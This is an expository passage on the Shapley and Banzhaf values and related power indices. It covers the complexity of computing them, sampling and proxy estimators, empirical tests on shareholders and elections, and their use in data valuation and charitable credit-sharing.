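The conflict between additivity and efficiency also arises when Pitz and Ferraz modify both power indices to reflect how willing parties are to work together. They multiply each coalition's usual weight by a power of its cohesion score, then rescale each player's weights to add up to 1. With these new weights, even the Shapley–Shubik index generally does not add up to 1 across players.

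Suppose that in the three-voter majority game, P and Q refuse to act without R, so the coalition of P and Q alone has a cohesion of 0 and every other coalition has a cohesion of 1. The modified Shapley–Shubik indices are 1/5 for P, 1/5 for Q and 1/3 for R. They add up to 11/15, and dividing by this total gives 3/11, 3/11 and 5/11. Pitz and Ferraz note that this rescaling restores efficiency but loses additivity, and they treat the unscaled version as the primary one.

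They overstate the trade-off when they call it inherent in any index that takes cohesion into account. It arises because each player's weights add up to 1 separately, so the players no longer share one set of probabilities for how the coalition forms. We could instead apply cohesion to the orders of arrival. If we rule out the two orders in which P and Q arrive first and keep the other four equally likely, R is pivotal in two of them and P and Q in one each, so the indices for P, Q and R are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. These add up to 1 without rescaling, and the rule is additive for fixed cohesion scores.

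## How are the values computed when there are many players?

Both values depend on the worth of every coalition, and each extra player doubles the number of coalitions. Going through the orders of arrival one by one would take even longer than going through the coalitions.

| Players | Coalitions | Orders of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.6 million |
| 20 | 1 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 2.7 × 10³² |
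| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ |

A computer that evaluates a million coalitions a second would need 18 minutes for 30 players and 36 years for 50.

In an arbitrary game, an exact method has to use the worth of every coalition, because each worth enters every player's share, with a plus sign if the player belongs to the coalition and a minus sign if not.

Shortcuts exist when the game has a known structure. On a straight highway with 50 segments, only unbroken stretches of road have dividends, and there are just 1,275 of these. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, studied a network in which each link has a weight and a coalition earns the total weight of the links among its members. Only pairs of players have dividends in this game, so a player's Shapley and Banzhaf values both equal half the total weight of that player's links.

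### Why weighted votes are hard

A weighted vote can also be described briefly, by giving the quota and each voter's number of votes. But this short description doesn't lead to a fast method, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length.

Suppose some voters have 2H votes in total, one more voter has a single vote, and a motion needs H + 1 votes to pass. The extra voter has a swing only when joining a group with exactly H votes in total. To find out whether this voter has any power, we must find out whether the others can split into two groups with equal votes.

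That question is a standard NP-complete problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" can be proved in a way that is quick to check, such as by listing voters with exactly H votes. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one. Prasad and Kelly (1990) proved in *NP-completeness of some problems concerning voting games* that checking whether a voter's power index is non-zero is NP-complete. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (2008) reports that finding two voters with the same Banzhaf index is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

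To calculate an index, we must count all the swings, not just find one. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP question. The hardest of these are #P-complete, and a fast method for any of them would let us quickly count the solutions to every NP question. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley–Shubik index is #P-complete, and Prasad and Kelly proved the same for the Banzhaf index.

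Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) found a technical difference between the two indices in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*. For any problem in #P, we can construct a weighted vote in which a voter has exactly as many swings as the problem has solutions. We cannot always do the same with the number of orders in which a voter is pivotal. With four or more voters, that number is always even, because s!(n − s − 1)! is even for every s. With three or fewer, there are at most six orders, so no vote can represent a problem with seven solutions. This does not make the Shapley–Shubik index any easier to compute.

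Approximation can be hard too. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, note that no fast method can guarantee an estimate within a constant factor of the Shapley–Shubik index unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Such an estimate would have to be 0 for a powerless voter and positive for anyone else, so a fast method for finding it would quickly answer the NP-complete question above.

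Voters' power can't be judged from their weights alone, as the example of the party with 2 of 100 seats showed. Adding one voter can also greatly change another's power. In an example from *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, three voters have 10 votes each, a fourth has 1, and a motion needs 16. The fourth voter is a null player. If another voter with 10 votes joins and the quota rises to 21, a motion needs the votes of any three of the five, so the voter with 1 vote is as powerful as the rest.

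### Counting coalitions by their votes

The values are hard to compute only when the weights have many digits. When the weights are small whole numbers, we can count coalitions without listing them, because whether a player swings a coalition depends only on how many votes the other members have in total.

Suppose four voters have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 6. We start with the empty coalition and add the voters one at a time. Each coalition counted so far either stays as it is or takes in the new voter, which adds one member and that voter's votes. We can ignore coalitions with 6 or more votes, since nobody has a swing on joining a coalition that already wins. The result is this table:

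| Members | 0 votes | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Any number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

To find a voter's swings, we need the coalitions without that voter, which we get by reversing the step that added the voter. For example, two coalitions have 5 votes. One of them consists of the 3-vote voter and a coalition with 2 votes, which leaves one coalition with 5 votes that does not include the 3-vote voter. Working from left to right along the bottom row gives the following counts for each voter:

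| Voter | 0 votes | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes | Swing on joining | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 votes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 5 votes | 5 |
| 3 votes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 to 5 votes | 3 |
| 2 votes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 or 5 votes | 3 |
| 1 vote | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 votes | 1 |

Each voter could join eight coalitions, so the Banzhaf indices are 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

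The Shapley–Shubik index also depends on the size of the coalition a voter joins, so we must do the same subtraction separately for each size. All the swings here come from joining one or two others. With four voters, a coalition of either size has a Shapley weight of 1/12, so the indices are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12.

Coalition sizes made no difference to this result, but they do if the quota rises to 7. The largest voter still has five swings, so its Banzhaf index stays at 5/8. One of those swings now comes from joining all three others, which has a weight of 3/12 instead of 1/12, so the Shapley–Shubik index rises from 5/12 to 7/12 even though the number of swings is the same.

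Tracking sizes adds as many as n rows to the table. Kakimura and Terai report that with n voters and a quota of q, the time to compute all the indices grows in proportion to nq for Banzhaf and n²q for Shapley–Shubik. In the US electoral college, if each state and the District of Columbia casts its votes as a bloc, there are 51 voters and the quota is 270. That makes nq about 14,000 and n²q about 700,000, compared with more than 2 × 10¹⁵ coalitions. Napel writes that Mann and Shapley first applied this kind of counting to the electoral college in 1962. The method is consistent with the hardness results, because a 30-digit quota would require a table with about 10³⁰ columns.

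Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, use the same table to divide a bankrupt debtor's estate. A coalition of creditors is worth whatever remains after all the other creditors are paid in full. They prove that the Shapley value for an estate of E is the sum of the Shapley–Shubik indices for quotas from 1 to E, with the claims as weights. If four creditors claim 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the estate is 5, each receives half their claim. If the estate is 6, they divide the sixth unit in the proportions found above, 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12.

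### Exact values for voting classifiers

*Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) applies counting to groups of classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. A group picks the class with the most votes and breaks ties at random. For each item, a coalition's worth is its chance of picking the right class, and the empty coalition is worth 0.

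With two classes, the classifiers that are right about an item are interchangeable, and so are those that are wrong, which makes the formulas simple. If r of the n classifiers are right, let K be the number of ways to choose r classifiers from n. Each classifier that is right has a Banzhaf value of (K + 1)/2ⁿ, and each that is wrong has −(K − 1)/2ⁿ. If two of three classifiers are right, K is 3, so the Banzhaf values are 1/2, 1/2 and −1/4. The Shapley values are 7/12, 7/12 and −1/6, which add up to 1, the worth of the full group.

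With two classes, the time to compute either value is proportional to the number of classifiers. With more classes, this is still true of the Banzhaf value, but the time for the Shapley value grows with the cube of the number of classifiers, again because the calculation must keep track of coalition sizes.

In the two-class experiments, Sarpe and colleagues' exact methods took less than a second even on the largest datasets, where some sampling methods took hundreds or thousands of seconds. For a group of 150 classifiers, a general algorithm for weighted votes took 10 to 1,000 times as long as their methods. The exact Shapley calculation was slow for 150 classifiers on the largest dataset with more than two classes. The methods work only if every classifier has one vote.

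### Sampling orders and coalitions

If a game has no convenient structure, we can estimate the values from a sample. For the Shapley value, we draw orders of arrival at random and average each player's payments. Suppose we draw two orders in the running example. The order A, C, B gives 0 to A, 90 to B and 30 to C, and the order B, C, A gives 120 to A and 0 to both B and C. The averages for A, B and C are 60, 45 and 15, while the true values are 55, 40 and 25. The estimates add up to 120 because the payments in every order do.

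Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the number of orders needed. In a vote, each payment is 0 or 1, so

ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²)

orders are enough to bring every voter's estimate within ε of the true index with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50 voters, about 38,000 orders give errors below 0.01 with 95% probability. This is compatible with the hardness of approximation, because an error of 0.01 is too large to tell a voter with an index of 0.0001 from a null player.

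The bankruptcy problem allows a stronger guarantee, because once we cut any claim larger than the estate down to the estate's size, each creditor's value is at least 1/n of their claim. Yamazaki and Matsui's bounds imply that with 50 creditors, 3.8 million orders bring every estimate within 5% of its true value with 95% probability. If the estate covers at least half the claims, each creditor's value is at least half their claim, and about 6,100 orders are enough.

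The simplest way to estimate a player's Banzhaf value is to draw random coalitions of the other players and average what the player adds to them. This is done separately for each player, so each computed worth helps to estimate only one player's value. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) developed a more efficient method to value training data. They draw coalitions from the whole set of players, including each player independently with probability 1/2. They then estimate a player's value as the average worth of the sampled coalitions with that player minus the average worth of those without, so every computed worth contributes to every player's estimate.

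Suppose the sample for the running example is A, AB, BC and ABC, with worths of 0, 60, 0 and 120. The three coalitions with A have an average worth of 60 and the one without A is worth 0, so A's estimate is 60. B's estimate is also 60, and C's is 60 − 30 = 30. The true values are 52.5, 37.5 and 22.5. B's estimate is much too high because the only sampled coalition without B is A alone, while two of the three with B also contain C, so the estimate includes some of what C adds.

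This example shows the price of sharing a sample. The method compares different coalitions instead of the same coalition with and without a player, so other players' contributions add noise. But it produces far more comparisons from the same number of worths. If all worths lie between 0 and 1, the number needed to bring every player's error below ε with probability 1 − δ grows as follows:

| Method | Number of worths grows in proportion to |
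|---|---|
| Shapley, random orders | n × log(n/δ)/ε² |
| Banzhaf, separate samples | n × log(n/δ)/ε² |
| Banzhaf, shared sample | log(n/δ)/ε² |

Wang and Jia call their method a unique advantage of the Banzhaf value. They prove that the same difference of averages cannot estimate the Shapley value, however we draw the coalitions. But a weighted version can. We draw a size s from 0 to n, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. For each player, we multiply the coalition's worth by (n + 1)/s if the player belongs to it and by −(n + 1)/(n − s) if not. The average of these numbers over many draws estimates the player's Shapley value.

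Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that the variance of this estimate grows only with the logarithm of n. For 1,000 players and worths between 0 and 1, each number being averaged has a variance of at most about 15, compared with 4 for a similar Banzhaf estimate. The Banzhaf value is therefore easier to estimate from shared samples, but only by a factor of about four in this case.

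The weighted method can also keep the Shapley estimates efficient. A sampled coalition smaller than N adds as much to its members' estimates as it subtracts from outsiders' estimates, so it doesn't change the total. If we calculate the grand coalition's contribution to each player's estimate, v(N)/n, exactly instead of sampling it, the estimates always add up to v(N). The Banzhaf total depends on the smaller coalitions, so its estimate still has sampling error.

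### Replacing the game with a simpler one

In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) use additivity to reduce the noise. They fit a simpler game, or proxy, to a sample of worths, choosing a type of game whose values a computer can calculate exactly. They then use shared samples to estimate the values of the difference between the real game and the proxy, and add these estimates to the proxy's exact values. A proxy closer to the real game leaves a smaller difference to estimate.

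The proxy can be an additive formula or a set of decision trees, which predict a coalition's worth through a series of checks on who belongs to it. Using the same sample to fit and correct the proxy biases the correction, because the proxy fits those coalitions unusually well. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the sample into ten parts, fit each proxy to nine of them and correct it with the tenth.

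The method was tested on models that make predictions from several input features. The features are the players, and a coalition's worth is the prediction when its features have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. With n features, each method could evaluate 40n coalitions, or 1,200 for 30 features. The table gives the mean error for the Shapley value over eight datasets, measured as the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values.

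| Method | Mean error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders (Permutation SHAP) | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| Fitted additive formula (Kernel SHAP) | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Fitted additive formula, better sampling (Leverage SHAP) | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Decision-tree proxy with correction | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

On datasets with at least 30 features, the tree proxy's mean error was 0.00009 for the Shapley value and 0.00006 for the Banzhaf value. The error may be larger for other kinds of model, because the models being explained were themselves made of decision trees. Using one tree proxy instead of ten was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but the error was typically 1.8 times as large.

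Thies and colleagues extended the approach to interactions, which measure the joint effect of two or more players, and tested it on 54 datasets. Their tree proxies also did well on models not made of trees, including language and image models. The correction improved estimates for single players but could worsen estimates for larger groups. For interactions among up to k of the n players, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the sample size. They recommend correcting the proxy mainly when there are fewer than 30 players or the sample is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. In a test on models that match images with text, the correction made the calculation take about ten times as long without improving the result.

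*A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution* (Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Shapley value with a rule that is faster to compute. It starts from two efficient rules. The first gives each player their stand-alone worth, the second gives each player what they add when they join last, and both then divide the remaining surplus or deficit equally. In the running example, the first rule gives 40, 40 and 40, and the second gives 70, 40 and 10. Their average is 55, 40 and 25, which is the Shapley value.

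This average requires only 2n + 1 worths. It equals the Shapley value in every three-player game, and in larger games whenever only single players and pairs have dividends. But if three of four players must cooperate to earn 1, the fourth, a null player, gets −1/8. Hiraki and colleagues modify the rule so that null players get 0. In their tests on prediction models, the modified rule stayed close to the exact Shapley values and was at least comparable in accuracy to existing approximations. But unlike a sampling estimate, it doesn't get closer to the Shapley value with more computing time.

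## When does it matter that the shares add up?

The Banzhaf shares would leave 7.5 of the highway operators' 120 undistributed, and in other games they add up to more than there is to pay. Anyone who has to pay out a fixed sum therefore needs an efficient rule. Dubey and colleagues call efficiency a natural requirement for fair division. They dropped it because they wanted to describe the prospects of a player in a particular role, and nobody has to pay those prospects out of a common fund.

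Weber, one of the three, rejected the Banzhaf index for weighted voting in a paper dated a month earlier, even though votes usually have no common fund either. He objected that the voters' beliefs about when they join a coalition contradict each other. He thought the same objection ruled out every measure except the Shapley–Shubik index.

### Influence or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover answer such objections by distinguishing two meanings of "power", which Leech (2002) describes in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*. They associate the Shapley–Shubik index with power as a share of a prize, which is what voters want when they seek office and the winners divide the spoils. The Banzhaf index is associated with power as influence. Voters who seek a policy want this kind of power because they want to control what the organisation does, and no bargain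 can redistribute the result's effects on each of them.

Suppose any two of three parties can form a government, and there are 12 ministries to hand out. The expected numbers of ministries must add up to 12, so three interchangeable parties can expect 4 each. If the same parties vote on whether to ban smoking, there is nothing to hand out, so it does no harm that their Banzhaf indices add up to 3/2.

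Coleman had earlier raised a more technical objection to the Shapley–Shubik index. In Leech's account, the 1 that a simple game assigns to a winning coalition is only a label for winning. The index shares out this label as if it were a quantity, and the same quantity in every vote, even though a vote on a tax and a vote on a war have very different consequences. Felsenthal and Machover themselves expressed doubts about the idea of power as a prize.

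The distinction shows why an influence measure need not be efficient, but it doesn't show that every influence measure should be the Banzhaf index.

### Straffin's models of voting

The choice between the indices also depends on how people vote. In Straffin's 1977 models, each voter supports a proposal with an unknown probability. The Banzhaf index gives a voter's chance of deciding the outcome when these probabilities are independent, and the Shapley–Shubik index gives that chance when all voters share the same probability.

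The two models predict very different results in a large body. With 101 independent voters, the number in favour is between 41 and 60 about 95% of the time. If the voters share one unknown probability of voting in favour, every number from 0 to 101 is equally likely, so the result falls in that range only about 20% of the time. Close votes are much rarer in this second model, and under majority rule a voter's chance of having a swing drops from about 1 in 13 to exactly 1 in 101.

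In the second model, the voters' chances of having a swing add up to 1 under every voting rule, although there is no prize to divide. The Shapley–Shubik index can therefore measure influence too, if voters respond to a proposal's merits in the same way. This weakens the link that Felsenthal and Machover draw between each index and one meaning of power, and makes the choice of index depend partly on how real voters behave.

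### Which index fits large shareholders?

Leech compared the indices using shareholder data. Independent evidence of who holds power in a voting body is rare, but for companies there are case studies and the judgement of people in finance. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who studied large American corporations in 1932, concluded that a holding of about 20% usually gave working control if no other shareholder was large. The London Stock Exchange's rules treated 30% as a controlling holding.

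Leech derived criteria for a good index from this evidence. The largest shareholder's index should almost always be close to 1 if the holding is above 30%, often if it is between 20% and 30%, sometimes if it is between 15% and 20%, and almost never if it is below 15%. The index should also usually be lower when the second-largest holding is larger.

The data covered 444 large British companies in 1985 or 1986, none with a majority shareholder, and included every holding above 0.25%. Leech could not observe the smaller holdings, so he calculated each index twice, first assuming that as few people as possible held the remaining shares, and then that infinitely many did. He used the normalised Banzhaf index. The table gives the largest shareholder's index in five of the companies, with a range where the two assumptions give different results.

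| Company | Largest holding | Second-largest | Shapley–Shubik index | Normalised Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0.28 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.25 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 0.45 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 0.36 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Berisford | 5.8% | 2.0% | 0.06 | 0.08–0.53 |

The largest shareholder's Banzhaf index differs sharply between Sun Life, where that shareholder has no serious rival, and Liberty, where a rival has a holding of almost exactly the same size, but the Shapley–Shubik index hardly differs. Among the 49 companies with a holding above 30%, the Shapley–Shubik index exceeded 0.95 in only two or three, depending on the assumption about small holdings, and the Banzhaf index in 29 or 32. Leech concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index should be rejected as an empirical measure, and found no reason in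 the data to reject the Banzhaf index.

This verdict is too favourable to the Banzhaf index. Even 32 out of 49 is not "almost always", and among the 85 companies whose largest holding was between 20% and 30%, the index exceeded 0.95 in only four or ten. A large rival explains some of these cases, as at Bulgin. The Banzhaf index is also more sensitive to the missing data, as the range for Berisford shows. Leech also assumed that a large shareholder could not take more than a proportional share of the profits, so power in his setting means influence.

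Straffin's models explain the gap at Sun Life. If thousands of small shareholders vote independently, the 77.8% of shares outside the largest holding split almost evenly, with about 38.9% on each side. The large shareholder's 22.2% then almost always decides the vote, which gives a Banzhaf index near 1. If the small shareholders all have the same unknown probability of voting in favour, the large shareholder decides only when that probability is between 0.357 and 0.643. The chance of this is 0.286, close to the 0.28 in the table.

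Low turnout could also explain why a 20% holding gives control. Leech notes that few shareholders attend company meetings and that many fund managers avoid voting. If two thirds of the other shares at Sun Life were not voted, the largest shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index would rise from about 0.28 to 0.86. The experts' rule of thumb therefore doesn't show that small shareholders vote independently.

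Earlier tests were inconclusive. According to Leech, William Riker found that French deputies who changed parties in 1953–54 did not gain power as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index. Steven Brams found that the outcomes of disagreements between the US House and Senate fitted the Banzhaf index better.

### Do election results look like coin tosses?

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) used election results to test the assumption that people vote independently. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, the winner's margin, as a fraction of all votes, typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. In the 2000 presidential election, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont, so its margins should typically be about a sixth as large as Vermont's.

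Coin tossing predicts that the margin in an election with n voters is proportional to n to the power −0.5. An exponent of 0 would mean that margins don't depend on the number of voters. For the margins in every state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. The exponents were also closer to 0 than to −0.5 in elections to state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and in European national elections.

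The reason is that voters' choices move together. A recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a whole state or country, and a larger electorate does not average out such a shift. To check this, Gelman and colleagues removed the national swing from the presidential results, shuffled the congressional districts at random and grouped them into artificial states. This also removed the regional patterns, and the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what coin tossing predicts.

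The exponent matters for the design of two-stage systems, in which each state or nation casts a bloc of votes. As Napel explains, a coin-tossing voter's chance of deciding the result within a nation is proportional to 1/√n. Citizens then have equal influence if each nation's Banzhaf index is proportional to the square root of its population. Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million. If margins don't depend on size, a voter's chance of being decisive is proportional to 1/n, and the larger nation should have 100 times as many votes. Gelman and colleagues' data as a whole suggest a chance proportional to about 1/n^0.9, which would give the larger nation 63 times as many.

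Their evidence also undermines Banzhaf's claim that the electoral college favours voters in large states. If electoral votes were exactly proportional to the number of voters, a Californian would have 6.2 times the influence of a Vermonter under the coin-toss model, but only 1.4 times under the rule that fits the data. In estimates from election forecasts between 1952 and 1992, the chance of casting a decisive vote likewise hardly depended on the size of the state.

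Leech defends the Banzhaf index as a measure of the rules alone, arguing that every combination of votes should count because each voter has the right to choose either side. Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political preferences. But they point out that treating all voters equally is different from treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, because a model can be completely symmetric between voters and still allow their votes to be correlated.

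This reply is convincing for large electorates. The shared-probability model also makes a voter's chance of being decisive proportional to 1/n, so in this respect the data are closer to the Shapley–Shubik index. They don't fully confirm that model, because it makes a 95% landslide as likely as an even split. The data are also weak evidence about a council of only fifteen members, where bargaining matters more.

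*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment in which subjects with different blocs of votes negotiated in supervised online chat rooms, designed so that trading votes was the main political force. Two standard power indices reflected the subjects' power, while other indices and the subjects' shares of the votes did not. The experiment removed the shared swings of opinion that Gelman and colleagues found in real elections, so the two results are compatible.

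### Ranking training data

Wang and Jia studied a use in which the total often doesn't matter. The players are the examples in a training set, and a coalition's worth is the accuracy of a model trained only on those examples. Someone who wants to remove bad examples needs only a ranking of all the examples, which stays the same if we multiply every value by the same positive number. Accuracy also isn't money that the examples must share. But if a company pays people for their data out of a fixed budget, efficiency is required again.

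The main problem is noise, because training a neural network involves random choices and two runs on the same examples give different accuracies. Wang and Jia asked which semivalue's ranking is hardest for noise to change. They consider two examples where, at every coalition size, adding the first instead of the second raises accuracy by at least τ on average. The safety margin is the smallest error in the measured worths that could remove or reverse the difference between the two examples' values, with the size of the error measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all coalitions.

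They proved that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) for n examples. Their formulas give the following margins, in multiples of τ:

| Number of examples | Last contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |

Intuitively, an error does most damage in the coalitions with the most weight, so equal weights leave no coalition especially vulnerable. With three examples, the Shapley and Banzhaf values have the same margin because they differ by the same amount for every player. With 20 examples, and so about a million coalitions, a typical error of 1.3% of τ per coalition can change the Shapley ranking if the errors fall in the worst places, while the Banzhaf ranking can withstand errors of up to half of τ.

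Wang and Jia valued the same images from the CIFAR10 dataset in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training, and compared how the runs ranked the images by value. The correlation between rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for the last contribution.

A stable ranking is useful only if it also identifies good data. In the first test of this, on 13 datasets, a neural network was trained more often on examples with higher values. Using Banzhaf values gave higher accuracy than using Shapley values on 12 datasets and equal accuracy on the other, but the median gain was only 0.7 percentage points.

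In the second test, they gave 10% of the examples a wrong label and flagged the 10% with the lowest values. The score is effectively the fraction of wrong labels found, and guessing would find 10%. The Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight datasets, worse on four and equally well on one. Wang and Jia describe the Banzhaf value as the best overall of the methods they compared. But where the Shapley value did better, the margins were large, for example 0.65 to 0.47 on fraud data and 0.57 to 0.36 on a dataset called Wind. The Shapley value averaged 0.35 over the 13 datasets, slightly above the Banzhaf value's 0.33.

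One possible reason is that the definition of the safety margin assumes the better example is better by at least τ at every coalition size. If a wrong label does visible harm in a small training set but is hardly noticeable in a larger one, the Banzhaf value gives most of its weight to coalitions where the harm is hard to detect. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their guarantee is also limited because it allows for the worst possible noise, which may be far from what training produces.

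Later work has kept the Banzhaf approach but also tried unequal weights. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) applies the approach to classifiers that label an item according to the most similar training examples. It cites a study of weighted Banzhaf values, in which each other player joins the coalition with a fixed probability that need not be 1/2. These values can be more robust when noise varies with coalition size, because they can put less weight on the noisiest sizes.

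### Sharing credit for charity

Efficiency is appealing in practice when several donors or charities claim credit for the same result. Effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways of doing good, have discussed how to divide such credit. They often measure a donor's impact by comparing the world with and without the donation. This counterfactual impact is what the donor adds when joining the coalition last.

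In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues for using the Shapley value instead of counterfactual impact. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs all their money and does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 in the joint project, so together they would claim 30 units when the project does only 15. If each tries to maximise counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project, although the separate ones would do 20 units in total. The Shapley value gives each of them 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so maximising it leads them to choose the separate projects.

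Counterfactual impact can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so we would still have it if either had never lived, and neither has any counterfactual impact. The Shapley value gives each half the credit. The EA Forum's topic page *Shapley values* recommends them to prevent double counting.

Participants in the debate have raised the Banzhaf value as an alternative, partly because it is 2-efficient, meaning that two charities cannot change their joint credit by reporting as one. But it has a serious drawback here, because the credit it assigns need not add up to the value the charities produce together. The next table shows the total credit in several of Sempere's examples.

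| Example | Actual total | Counterfactual | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob's joint project | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Invention of calculus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four parties, all needed to save one life | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One job worth 100, three suitable applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 | 125 |
| Ten people release the same harmful AI model | −10 million | 0 | −10 million | −0.2 million |

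With two parties, the Banzhaf value avoids double counting because it equals the Shapley value. When four parties are all necessary, it credits them with only half the life between them. In the hiring example its shares add up to too much, with 87.5 for the organisation and 12.5 for each applicant. In the last example, where one person releasing the model is enough to do the damage, it assigns almost none of the responsibility.

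Sempere acknowledges that the Shapley value has a weakness too, since the result depends on how we divide the world into players. In one example, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government is one player, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government consists of ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000. Under the Banzhaf value, it falls further, from 250,000 to about 490. 2-efficiency doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the joint credit of two players the same when they merge, but not the credit of an outsider.

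Sempere also claims that if everyone maximises their Shapley value per dollar, they together maximise total cost-effectiveness. Critics answer that this fails once other people have committed themselves. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project. Alice can now add 15 units of good by completing it or 10 by funding something else, so she should complete it. A simple Shapley calculation still credits her with 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for the alternative, so she would make the worse choice if she followed it.

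The criticism is sound for decisions about where to give, because donors need to know what their money will change, given what others will do. An efficient rule, meaning one whose shares add up to the total, is useful afterwards, when someone wants to add up the results that many organisations report without counting the same life twice.

### Games that no semivalue can tell apart

Both values discard information about who works well with whom. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, analyses pairs of different games in which every semivalue gives each player the same share in one game as in the other. Such pairs exist whenever there are at least four players. Fried credits this discovery to earlier authors, who had described all such pairs by 2003, and adds a simpler description in terms of dividends.

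For example, suppose a coalition of s players earns s², so that one player earns 1, two earn 4, three earn 9 and all four earn 16. In a second game, A and B work unusually well together, as do C and D, while A and C get in each other's way, as do B and D. Only the worths of pairs change:

| Pair | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| AB, CD | 4 | 5 |
| AC, BD | 4 | 3 |
| AD, BC | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values both give each of the four players 4 in both games. Every other semivalue also gives each player the same share in one game as in the other. But the difference between the games matters to a manager who has to split the players into two teams. In the second game, AB and CD earn 10 in total, while AC and BD earn only 6.

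Shares don't show this because a semivalue gives every member of a coalition the same fraction of its dividend, and that fraction depends only on the coalition's size. A player's share therefore depends only on the total dividend, at each size, of the coalitions that include the player. In the first game, every pair has a dividend of 2, so the dividends of A's three pairs add up to 6. In the second, A's pairs have dividends of 3, 1 and 2, which also add up to 6.

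With three players, such changes are impossible because the totals determine every dividend. In the running example, A's pairs have a total dividend of 90, B's have 60 and C's have 30. The dividend of AB must then be (90 + 60 − 30)/2 = 60, and we can find the other two in the same way. With n players, all the semivalues together give n² − n + 1 independent numbers, but describing a game takes 2ⁿ − 1. That is 13 out of 15 for four players and 91 out of 1,023 for ten.

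This also applies to well-behaved games such as the two in the example, which are convex, meaning that a player's contribution never falls when the coalition gets larger. Fried also examined all 7,579 possible voting rules for five voters in which extra support never turns a win into a loss. Of these, 2,524 gave every voter the same number of swings at each coalition size as some other rule. Some of these matching rules differ only in which voter plays which role, but others differ in structure. None of the 3,285 weighted votes was among the 2,524, and Fried conjectures that a weighted vote never shares all its swing counts with another rule.

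How much a semivalue misses depends on the game. Fried measured the part of a ten-player game that semivalues can detect, as a fraction of the sum of the squared worths. This fraction was at least 90% for examples of bankruptcy, airport costs and weighted majority voting, but only 9% for random games. The contrast is weaker if we square dividends instead of worths, which gives 64% for random games.

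Treating players symmetrically causes the loss of information. Weighted Shapley values divide each dividend in proportion to fixed weights for the players, and Fried proves that the shares under all positive weights together determine the game. If A and B have twice the weight of C and D, for example, A receives 4.67 in the first game and 4.50 in the second. Weighted shares also add up to the total, so that requirement does not cause the loss.
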